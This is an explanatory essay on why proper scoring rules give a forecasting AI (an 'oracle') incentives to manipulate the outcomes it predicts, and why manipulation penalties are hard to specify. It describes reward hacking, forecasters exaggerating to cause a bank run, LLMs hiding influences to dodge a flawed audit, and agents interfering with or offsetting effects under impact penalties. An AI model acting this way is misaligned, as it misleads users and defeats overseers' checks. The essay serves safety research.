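# Penalising Manipulative Forecasts: Why the Reward Is Hard to Specify

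## How forecasts are scored, and what goes wrong when a forecast changes the outcome

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to an uncertain event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 10% chance of a run on a bank. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the actual outcome into a reward for the forecaster. Under the best-known rules, which date from around 1950, forecasters maximise their expected reward by reporting exactly what they believe. This assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. But depositors who read that their bank will probably fail may rush to withdraw their money, which helps cause the failure. A forecaster who foresees this can sometimes get a higher reward by publishing a forecast that influences the outcome in their favour.

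The problem has drawn attention in AI safety because of a proposed design called an oracle, an AI system that makes forecasts and does not otherwise pursue goals in the world. Scoring rules look like a natural way to train one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined how the incentives of a forecaster scored this way, human or machine, change when its forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for manipulation from the score, but this requires defining manipulation precisely enough to measure it, which is roughly as hard as specifying a good reward in the first place.

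### Paying a forecaster to be honest

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, complained that some forecasters were "playing the system" because they often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their scores than to work out the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a scoring method meant to influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". It assigns 1 to the outcome that happened and 0 to each outcome that did not, subtracts the forecast probability from each value, squares the differences and adds them up. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. In his worked example, it rained on three days out of ten. The actual forecasts had an average score of 0.19, while a forecaster with no skill who put down 30% every day would have averaged 0.42.

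Subtracting Brier's penalty from 1 gives a version of the quadratic rule in which higher scores are better. If a forecaster reports probability p for rain, the reward is 2p − p² − (1 − p)² when it rains and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² when it stays dry.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% earns 0.82 in the rain and 0.02 in the dry, an average of 0.58. Bluffing with 90% earns 0.98 in the rain but −0.62 in the dry, an average of 0.50. Claiming certainty averages only 0.40. The pattern is general. With q for the true probability, the expected score of reporting p works out to

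S(p, q) = [q² + (1 − q)²] − 2(p − q)².

The part in brackets does not contain p, so the report has no effect on it. The forecaster controls only the second part, a penalty for inaccuracy that is zero if and only if p equals q.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so scores are never above zero. A forecaster with the same 70% belief averages −0.611 by reporting it honestly, −0.765 by reporting 90%, and minus infinity by claiming certainty, since there is a 30% chance of an infinite loss. The rule matters for AI because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

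Both rules are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(p, q) for the expected score of report p when the true probability is q. A rule is strictly proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, with equality only when p = q. A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome may look sensible, but it fails this test. Under that rule, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it does not. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.58, while reporting 100% has an expected score of 0.70. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not therefore maximises their expected score by reporting 100%.

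### Predictable worlds pay better

The bracketed term in the formula above, G(q), is the expected score of an honest report. For the quadratic rule it is 0.5 when the true probability is 50%, 0.58 at 70%, 0.82 at 90% and 0.98 at 99%. An honest forecaster in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred will therefore outscore an equally honest colleague in a town where it rains on half of all days, even if neither has any skill beyond knowing the local averages. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different places or seasons mix up how good the forecaster is with how predictable the weather is. The usual correction, a skill score, measures performance relative to a reference forecast, but it is generally not proper.

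Every proper rule has this shape, for a reason that needs only a little geometry. Fix a report p and let the true probability q vary. The expected score is a weighted average of two fixed payments, so plotted against q it is a straight line. Each possible report gives a different line. An honest forecaster under a proper rule always gets the highest line available at the true q, so G traces the upper edge of a whole family of straight lines, and such an edge can only be convex: it bends upward, like a bowl. Gneiting and Raftery prove the converse too. Any strictly convex G yields a strictly proper rule, in which reporting p amounts to choosing the line that touches the curve at p:

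S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), where G′ is the slope of G.

If a forecaster's reward depends only on one report and one outcome, the scoring rule cannot be strictly proper and also give the forecaster the same expected reward in every world. Strict properness requires the expected reward from honest forecasts to follow a strictly convex curve, which cannot be flat.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules reward predictability in either direction because they treat the two outcomes alike, so G is lowest at 50% and rises toward both ends. Some other strictly proper rules are asymmetric. With G(q) = q², for instance, an honest forecaster's expected score rises with the event's probability over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the forecaster benefits if the event becomes more likely, even when that makes the outcome less predictable.

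None of this does any harm as long as the forecaster cannot influence q. More predictable outcomes still earn higher expected scores, but the forecaster has no way to make an outcome more predictable.

### Forecasts that people act on

John McCarthy gave an early general characterisation of proper scoring rules in 1956. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his subjective probabilities. The 1956 paper stated the condition that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event. Most later work left this condition implicit, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

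A rain forecast doesn't change whether it rains, but many other forecasts may affect the outcomes they predict. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples with opposite effects. A model that predicts a high risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A model that predicts a high risk of readmission may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes the forecast look wrong.

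Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the subject its current name and brought it into machine learning. They call a prediction performative when it changes the distribution of what it predicts. Their opening example is a bank that judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace the concern that forecasts can change outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that invalidated it.

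The influence function f(p) is the true probability of the event once forecast p is public. For rain, f is constant because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f and the person paying does not, which seems the right assumption for a highly capable AI system and a much less capable overseer. The overseer therefore cannot simply look up how a forecast has changed the probability.

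A forecast p is self-consistent if it is accurate once published, meaning f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that at least one such forecast exists whenever f is continuous. In the two-outcome case, f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the graph of a continuous f must meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p.

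Where f jumps, there may be no accurate forecast. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives the example of an authority that intervenes whenever the forecast probability of a bad outcome exceeds 50%. The outcome has an 80% chance without intervention and a 25% chance with it. Any forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any forecast at or below 50% is too low. The quadratic rule still gives these inaccurate forecasts different expected scores. The highest goes to a forecast of exactly 50%, at which the authority does nothing and the real chance is 80%.

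The score-maximising forecast is the one with the highest expected score once its own influence counts, the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). The technical literature calls it performatively optimal. Under the quadratic rule this quantity is

G(f(p)) − 2(p − f(p))².

The report now affects both parts of the expected score. An accurate report keeps the second part small, and a report that makes the outcome more predictable makes the first part large. A small shift away from a self-consistent forecast adds an inaccuracy penalty proportional to the square of the shift, while the gain from predictability is proportional to the shift itself. For small enough shifts the gain is larger, unless the self-consistent forecast is exactly 50%, where G is flat, or f is flat at that forecast. A dishonest report can therefore score better than an honest one at almost every self-consistent forecast strictly between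 0% and 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for smooth strictly proper scoring rules.

A coin example used by Perdomo and colleagues shows a mild form of the effect. Using numbers chosen for convenience, suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the published forecast of heads. The only self-consistent forecast is 75%, which has an expected score of 0.625 under the quadratic rule. The score-maximising forecast is about 83%, which raises the chance of heads to about 77% and has an expected score of 0.633. The forecaster therefore overstates the odds by almost seven percentage points for a gain of less than 0.01. This distortion can occur even when there is only one self-consistent forecast and the forecast has little influence on the outcome.

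### The bank run

Having several to choose among makes things worse. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on that basis. The influence function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. If the newspaper prints one of them, the chance of a run equals the printed figure. For forecasts between these values, the resulting chance is roughly the published one. For example, a published 30% leads to a 24.6% chance of a run, and a published 75% leads to about 77%.

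Putting this function into the quadratic rule gives the following.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Best possible score in that world | Lost to inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
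| 100% | 94.6% | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The honest 60% forecast scores badly because it leaves the outcome very uncertain. No other strictly proper rule could make it score highest of the three honest forecasts, since 60% lies between 10% and 90%, and a strictly convex G is always higher at at least one end of an interval than at any point inside it. The honest 10% and 90% forecasts tie at 0.82, so this rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either, even though the bank will very likely survive the week in one case and very likely fail in the other.

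The highest possible score is 0.892, which a forecaster gets by dishonestly announcing that a run is certain. The announcement makes a run 94.6% likely, so it is wrong by 5.4 percentage points, which lowers the score by about 0.006. But it also makes the outcome more predictable than the honest 90% forecast does, which raises the score by about 0.078. A forecaster who maximises the quadratic score therefore publishes an inaccurate forecast and very probably causes the bank to fail, although the reward includes no term for bank failure.

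It is partly luck that the forecast with the best score leads to the bad outcome. Announcing a 0% chance of a run leaves an 8.1% chance of one, and the best low forecast, about 3%, scores 0.844. If f were slightly different near zero, the forecaster would score best by reassuring everyone. The forecast would still be inaccurate, but the bank would be much safer.

Certainty is the best report only under the quadratic rule, which gives a finite penalty for being certain and wrong. Under the logarithmic rule, a 5.4% chance of being certain and wrong has an infinite expected penalty, so the best report drops to about 97%. A run is then about 94% likely, and the expected score is −0.252, compared with −0.325 for an honest report of either 10% or 90%.

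This toy model assumes a forecaster who knows f exactly and cares only about maximising expected score. Under both of the most widely used scoring rules, that forecaster has an incentive to manipulate the outcome, even though an accurate and harmless forecast (10%) is available. Whether AI systems trained on forecasting come to behave this way is a separate, empirical question.

### What should the designer subtract?

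To deal with the bank run problem, a designer will want to keep the scoring rule and subtract a penalty for manipulation. In ordinary speech, a forecast is manipulative if the forecaster chose it partly for its effect on the world. But a scoring rule doesn't take the forecaster's reasons as input, so the designer has to base the penalty on a proxy that can be computed.

Inaccuracy is a natural thing to penalise, since the highest-scoring forecast was inaccurate. A large enough penalty on the gap between p and f(p) would remove the incentive to announce certainty. But it would leave the forecaster indifferent between the honest 10% and the honest 90%, so the bank's survival would depend on which one the forecaster happened to choose. The penalty is also difficult to apply, because the designer sees only whether a run happened and cannot tell from a single run whether its probability was 94.6%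 or 100%.

Another option is to penalise influence directly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner offer a decomposition that seems suited to this. They split a predictor's performance into learning, which is how well it does on the world as some earlier predictor left it, and steering, which is whatever it gains by changing that world. Suppose a predictor announces that a bank run is certain. This forecast scores 0.892 in the world it creates. It would have scored 0.80 in the world produced by the honest 90% forecast, so steering accounts for 0.092 if that world is the baseline. If the baseline is instead the world produced by the honest 10% forecast, steering accounts for 1.692. The amount depends almost entirely on the baseline, the imagined course of events against which the designer measures the effect. A penalty on steering can even fall more heavily on the better forecast. With the 90% world as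 baseline, the reassuring and perfectly accurate 10% forecast has a steering term of 1.28, many times that of the announcement that wrecks the bank.

The designer could instead penalise the harm. In the bank example, a penalty of just 0.06 for every run is enough to make the low forecasts score best. The forecaster would then publish about 3% when the real chance is about 8%, which is also a distortion, and depositors might resent it. The larger difficulty is that this works only because everyone agrees a bank run is bad and can recognise one. For a system that forecasts elections, epidemics and wars, the designer would need to set a penalty for every outcome the forecasts might bring about, and rewarding accuracy was appealing because it didn't require such a list.

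Researchers have proposed six ways around the problem. The first two are penalties, one for reports that an audit finds to differ from the truth, and one for a forecast's effect on the world, measured from some baseline. The next two change the scoring, either by using a rule under which distortion doesn't raise the score or by scoring only the forecasts that nobody has read. The fifth is to train a forecaster without giving it credit for its influence. The sixth is to ask competing forecasters to predict the outcome of each possible action.

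## Penalising reports that differ from the truth

Subtracting a penalty for manipulation is a form of reward shaping, which means adding terms to a reward to steer what an agent learns. The practice comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to take the actions that bring the most reward. Work from the late 1990s showed how shaping can backfire and proved a condition under which it is safe, but no penalty that would stop a forecaster from manipulating can meet that condition.

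### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent got extra reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

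Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the problem with an example in which every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent that shuttles back and forth gains 1 point per round trip. Given unlimited time, it outscores any agent that goes to the goal.

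Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the world. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent scales down rewards for each step it has to wait. In the toy example (with γ = 1), a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal still pays 3 extra for a step forward, but it takes 3 away for a step back, so round trips gain nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form leave the agent's best policy, its rule for choosing actions, exactly as it was. They also proved that adding any other kind of term can lead the agent to a worse policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

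Adding up the rewards over an episode of N steps shows why. Each intermediate state's potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out, everything cancels except the two ends:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start).

The agent cannot control where it starts but may have some control over where it ends up. Grześ gives an example with two final states, one that pays 0 and has a potential of 1,000 and one that pays 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent prefers the state that pays 0 for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this. Shaping then shifts all returns from a given start by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. Müller and Kudenko (2025) give this guarantee as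 the reason the method is still common.

A forecast is an episode with a single step. The forecaster publishes a report, the outcome arrives and the episode ends. With zero potential at the end, the shaping term is the constant −Φ(start), so a forecaster who scored best by reporting that a bank run was certain still does. Counting publication as a separate stage makes no difference, because its potential cancels. If the designer gave the final states unequal potentials, say −0.06 for a run and 0 for no run, the shaping term would act as the fine for bad outcomes from the bank example, which works by changing the optimum.

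Any penalty that deters manipulation has to change which report is best. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, so the designer needs another argument that the new best report is the honest one.

### An audit and a fine

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses the most direct penalty of this kind. Chan supposes that the user of a forecast can audit the forecaster and penalise misreporting. For example, investigators can subpoena a financial institution's documents to find out whether it misreported an important economic figure.

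In the model, an event has probability p before anyone publishes a forecast. The forecaster knows p and publishes a report r, which changes the probability to f(r). (In the previous section p stood for the published forecast, which is now r.) Chan counts only r = p as honest, and considers two influence functions. Under drift, the probability moves part of the way towards the report:

f(r) = αr + (1 − α)p.

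The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much influence the forecaster has. At α = 0 the report has no effect, and at α = 1 every report makes itself true. For example, a forecast of high inflation pushes prices up by leading people to buy goods before their savings lose value.

Under reversion, an extreme report pulls the probability towards 50%:

f(r) = 0.5ψ(r) + (1 − ψ(r))p, where ψ(r) = 4(r − 0.5)².

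The weight ψ is 0 for a report of 50% and 1 for a report of 0% or 100%. The example here is an election in which supporters of a near-certain winner stay at home.

The expected audit penalty is c times D(r, p), where c is the penalty for failing an audit and D(r, p) is the chance of failing one. D is a Bregman divergence, a kind of smooth measure of how far r is from p that is zero only when they are equal. For the exact results, Chan uses (q/2)(r − p)², where q is now a constant that sets how readily audits catch a gap. The expected penalty is then (qc/2)(r − p)², so it is four times as large for a report that is 20 points off as for one that is 10 points off.

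Chan proves that under either kind of influence, no strictly proper scoring rule makes r = p the best report, however large c is, for any p strictly between 0 and 1 other than 0.5. The proof for drift compares slopes at the honest report. As in the previous section, a tiny shift in the report costs almost nothing in accuracy, while the gain from influence is proportional to the shift. The audit penalty hardly changes either, because a smooth function that is zero at r = p and positive on both sides must be flat at r = p. If s(x) is the payment to a forecaster who gave probability x to the actual outcome, the slope of the expected reward at r = p is

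α[s(p) − s(1 − p)].

Under a strictly proper rule, s rises with x. The slope is therefore positive when p is above 50% and negative when it is below, and some exaggeration increases the reward in either case. Raising c does not help, because c multiplies a slope of zero.

Chan's proof is for scoring rules that treat the two outcomes alike, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it covers only two-outcome events and particular influence functions. The slope argument is more general. A smooth audit penalty centred on any self-consistent forecast has zero slope at that forecast, so it cannot remove the incentive to distort described in the previous section.

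### How much honesty a penalty buys

For the quadratic rule under drift, Chan solves for the best report exactly:

r = p + (2αp − α) / (qc + 2 − 4α).

The formula holds when qc is greater than 4α − 2. If it gives a value below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0% or 100%, respectively. The paper's second derivative has a sign error (+qc should be −qc), but the formula is correct. With no audit, it gives the same best report as the coin example in the previous section, about 83% when p is 0.75 and α is 0.2.

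Now suppose the event has a 70% chance and α is 0.5. The best report simplifies to 0.7 + 0.2/qc.

| Audit weight qc | Best report | Actual chance after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% |
| 20 | 71% | 70.5% |
| 200 | 70.1% | 70.05% |

With no penalty, the formula does not apply, but the expected reward rises steadily with the report, so the best report is 100%. A light penalty does not change this here, because the best report stays at 100% until qc passes two thirds. From qc = 2 onwards, each tenfold increase in qc cuts the exaggeration by a factor of ten but never removes it.

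Few users would mind a forecast of 71% when the truth is 70%, so the impossibility result is less damaging than it sounds, as long as the audits work as described. But the audits have to be remarkably good, because they must distinguish a misreport that small from none at all. With q at its maximum of 2, a weight of 20 means a fine of 10, ten times the largest loss the scoring rule can impose. A forecaster who reports 71% faces that fine with a probability of one in ten thousand.

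Chan also computed the best reports numerically for two other strictly proper rules, the logarithmic and the spherical, by trying 500 evenly spaced reports for each case. A higher audit cost again brought the report closer to p, and under drift a larger α generally pushed it further away. Forecasters exaggerate away from 50% under drift and hedge towards it under reversion. The quadratic and spherical rules stayed closer to honesty than the logarithmic rule under reversion, but under drift no rule was closest for every p. A user who does not know which kind of influence is at work therefore cannot pick the best rule or tell whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

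### An honest forecast that is wrong by 26 points

Under drift, f(p) = p, so the report that the audit requires is still accurate once published, but under reversion it is not. For example, a candidate might have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. If the forecaster reports 90%, enough supporters stay at home to cut the chance to 64.4%. The self-consistent forecast is about 78%.

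Without an audit, the quadratic score is highest for a report of about 70%, which leaves the candidate with an 83% chance, so the report is wrong by 13 points. A very heavy audit penalty pushes the report up to 90%, where it is wrong by almost 26 points. The penalty roughly doubles the error readers face because it is based on the gap between the report and a probability that no longer holds once the report is public.

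Chan does not include this calculation but acknowledges the underlying difficulty. He treats every report other than p as manipulation, and notes that if every report would change the probability, the forecaster "has no choice but to manipulate the world". Chan suggests that the natural question is then which manipulation would benefit the user most, a question that an audit of r against p cannot answer.

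### Removing the flat spot

Two more calculations, which are not in Chan's paper, help separate the faults a designer can fix from the deeper ones. The first changes the shape of the penalty. Chan's proof requires the penalty to be flat at the honest report, but a designer can choose one that isn't, such as λ|r − p|, which grows in proportion to the gap between r and p. In the example with a 70% chance and α = 0.5, reporting r instead of 70% raises the expected score, before the penalty, by 0.2(r − 0.7). If λ exceeds 0.2, the penalty outweighs this gain for every other r, so the best report is exactly 70%.

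Under drift and the quadratic rule, any λ above 1 is enough for every p and every α, so the designer does not need to know how much influence the forecaster has. No single weight is enough for the logarithmic rule, because the difference between its scores for the two outcomes, ln(p/(1 − p)), grows without limit in magnitude as p approaches 0 or 1.

This repair works perfectly only if the auditor knows p exactly. Noise in the auditor's estimate rounds off the sharp corner in the expected penalty. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve around the true 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the forecaster cannot predict the error in any one estimate. With λ = 1, the best report is the 60th percentile of the auditor's estimates, or about 72.5%. The forecaster again gains by exaggerating a little, though the designer can make the exaggeration as small as they like by raising λ.

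### When the auditor is wrong

Systematic error is much more harmful than noise. Go back to the smooth penalty, and suppose the auditor believes the chance is 60% when it is really 70%. The penalty is now (qc/2)(r − 0.6)². Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero gives

0.2 − qc(r − 0.6) = 0, so r = 0.6 + 0.2/qc.

At qc = 2 the best report is 70%, which is correct only because the forecaster's exaggeration happens to cancel the auditor's error. As the penalty grows, the best report approaches the auditor's estimate of 60%: it is 61% at qc = 20 and 60.1% at qc = 200.

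This penalty also hides much of what the forecaster knows. With α = 0.5 and an auditor who believes a, the best report is a + (p − 0.5)/qc. If a = 60% and qc = 20, the forecaster reports 61% when the true chance is 70% and 62% when it is 90%, so readers see only one point of a twenty-point difference. The sharp-cornered penalty with λ = 1 hides the whole difference, because the forecaster reports exactly 60% in both cases.

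People consult forecasters for knowledge they lack themselves. If the auditor's estimate is good enough to justify a heavy penalty, the user could have asked the auditor instead. Chan concedes that the assumed form of the audit "implicitly encodes knowledge of p" and that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the truth.

The subpoena example suggests a partial answer. Investigators who read a bank's internal memos can learn what the bank believed without forecasting anything themselves. Auditing is then easier than forecasting, so the penalty makes sense. The equivalent for an algorithm is much less clear, and Chan leaves open how to impose an audit cost on one. Imposing the penalty seems easy, since a designer can subtract any number from a training reward. Establishing what the system believed, or what the truth was, is harder. A later section discusses whether another AI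 system could do this as a judge.

### Paying a salary

If influence pays because the forecaster earns more in some outcomes than in others, the designer can pay the same amount in all of them. Chan proposes a constant reward k, so that the forecaster's expected reward is

k − cD(r, p).

Only the audit term now depends on the report, and it is smallest at r = p. Any positive c works, because the forecaster gains nothing by misreporting. In the bank example, a salaried forecaster has no financial interest in whether the bank survives. For human experts, Chan compares the arrangement to a fixed wage that makes the job worth taking, plus an expected penalty for misreporting.

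The previous section showed that a strictly proper rule based on one report and one outcome cannot give the same reward in every world. The salary avoids this limit by adding a third input, the audit, which then becomes the only check on the report. Under a scoring rule, an outcome such as rain or a bank run tests the forecast whatever anyone believed beforehand, but the salary doesn't depend on the outcome. If the auditor mistakenly believes the probability is 60%, the forecaster maximises its reward by reporting 60%, however small the penalty's weight.

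The model also assumes that the forecaster already knows p. Chan lists this as a limitation, because a good scoring rule should encourage forecasters to learn about the world and to report what they learn. A salaried forecaster gains from research only if it helps predict what the auditor will conclude.

### Which reports to check

In Chan's model, the chance of failing an audit depends directly on the gap between the report and the truth. Real auditors have limited budgets and must decide what to check before they know how large the gap is. If they concentrate on the most striking reports, they create a further incentive to misreport.

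*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect for a different kind of report, in which a language model states how much each part of a question influenced its answer. An auditor can check such a statement by changing one part, such as a number in a maths problem, and seeing whether the answer changes. With three trials per part, the check is noisy. If changing a part alters the answer half the time and the model truthfully reports 50%, it still loses 0.083 on average under a quadratic score each time an auditor checks that part. If auditors check parts in proportion to their reported importance, the model can avoid all such losses by reporting that nothing mattered.

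A simulated agent that maximised its expected score under this audit rule reported 63.1% of the parts truthfully and the other 36.9% as having no influence. When the chance of a check did not depend on the report, the agent was always truthful. Spreading 10% of the audit budget evenly over all the parts, and allocating the rest according to the reports, raised truthful reporting to about 98%. The logarithmic and spherical rules produced the same pattern. Adding a bonus for every part reported as important backfired much like the bicycle reward, because the agent claimed influence for parts that had none.

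Zhang and colleagues also gave five commercial language models a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected payoff of each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide influences under the flawed audit rule and to report truthfully under the sound one. They adapted to the rule much less when they had only a description of it.

None of these reports affected the thing it described, so the experiments do not test performative forecasts. But the same incentive should apply to them. If users audit only alarming forecasts, and even an honest forecaster loses some reward in an audit because the auditor's estimates are noisy, then the forecaster has a reason to sound calm. Choosing some forecasts to audit at random should help without extra resources, but it does not correct for bias in the auditor's estimates.

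### Penalties without an auditor

A designer who wants to avoid estimating p could use regularisation, which adds a term that favours certain predictions whatever the truth is. Perdomo and colleagues showed that in their setting this can bring the score-maximising prediction close to a stable one. Oesterheld and colleagues object that regularisation would make a scoring rule improper, so that it would fail to reward honesty even for events that forecasts cannot influence. For example, adding a penalty of (r − 0.5)² to Chan's quadratic rule would lead a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain to report 60%.

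Boeken and colleagues have a better idea, which is to let repeated outcomes take the place of the auditor. Suppose that the same forecast r applies to n separate cases, and that the event happens in a share p̂ of them. For a two-outcome event, the forecaster pays

(p̂ − r)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second part corrects for chance variation. For any n of at least 2, the penalty on average equals (r − f(r))², the squared error of the forecast after publication.

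With two cases and a forecast of 70%, the forecaster receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens in both, a penalty of 0.49 if it happens in neither, and a reward of 0.21 if it happens in exactly one. These average out to zero if the true chance is 70%, and to a net penalty if it is anything else. In the drift example, a forecaster who announces 100% and thereby makes the true chance 85% receives a penalty of 1 if the event happens in neither case and no penalty otherwise. The average penalty is 0.0225, the square of the 15-point error.

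This penalty replaces the score, so the forecaster no longer gets a higher reward when outcomes are predictable. Boeken and colleagues prove that when an accurate forecast exists, only accurate forecasts minimise the average penalty. Noise in a small sample affects the size of the penalty on a given occasion, but not which forecast is best. Because the method measures accuracy after publication, it would favour a forecast of 78% over one of 90% in the election example.

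The method requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast. A hospital that gives the same risk estimate to many similar patients can meet this condition, but a newspaper with one forecast about one bank cannot. Even with enough cases, the penalty would not protect the bank's depositors, because any penalty on inaccuracy alone leaves the forecaster indifferent between the two honest forecasts, 10% and 90%.

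## Penalising a forecast for its effect on the world

A penalty on influence can distinguish between the two honest forecasts in the bank example, 10% and 90%. If the chance of a run would be 10% without a forecast, publishing 10% changes nothing, while publishing 90% probably destroys the bank. The designer compares the world after publication with how it would have been without the forecast, and subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the difference.

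The idea of penalising a forecast for its effect on the world comes from research on side effects, which are unrequested changes an AI system makes to its surroundings that nobody thought to forbid. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase if its reward doesn't mention vases. Nobody can list everything that could go wrong, so some researchers tried to penalise disruption in general. The system should do its task and "do nothing else", as Naiff and Goel (2023) put it in *Low-impact agency*.

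### Low impact as a term in the reward

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the objective of such a system as

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no success can make up for an enormous impact. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the system on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the starting signal has to pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal arriving and ¬X for the signal failing.

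Every action moves some atoms, so the comparison needs a coarser description of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest millions or even billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one possible combination of their values, then

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

This definition ignores effects that nobody could foresee. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes differently because of it and tips a very close election. The definition doesn't count this as high impact, since any number of small events could have done the same. It suits forecasting rather well, because a forecaster who causes a bank run does so by making one foreseeably more likely.

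The proposal is purely theoretical, and it is hard to apply to systems that act by sending messages. People may pass a message on, comment on it and change their plans, so a low-impact system might have to stay silent. One solution is to exempt the message by comparing the real world with one in which a random generator happened to send the same words. The system must then have little effect by any other route. This would stop a forecaster from breaking into the bank's computers, but not from announcing a run on the bank. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the exempted message can still be very dangerous.

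### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning at the AI laboratory DeepMind. At each step their agent receives

r − β·d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β is a weight. They tried out different baselines and measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time.

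The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was before the agent acted. One gridworld is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so agents with this baseline and either of the paper's two preferred measures took the dish off the belt. This fault, in which the agent prevents changes it did not cause, is called interference. A flood forecaster might do the same. If the baseline is the town on Monday, with everyone at home, the penalty counts people who leave because they can see the river rising, so the forecaster gains by publishing a reassuring forecast that keeps them at home.

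The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, which for a forecaster means publishing nothing. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone, but they failed a different test that rewarded them for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Undoing its own effect like this is called offsetting.

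A forecaster who publishes daily could face the same incentive. On Monday, the forecaster earns a good score for an accurate flood warning, and many people leave their homes. From Tuesday, each empty house counts as a deviation from the world without forecasts. The forecaster can then gain by understating the risk in the next forecast so that people come home before the water arrives.

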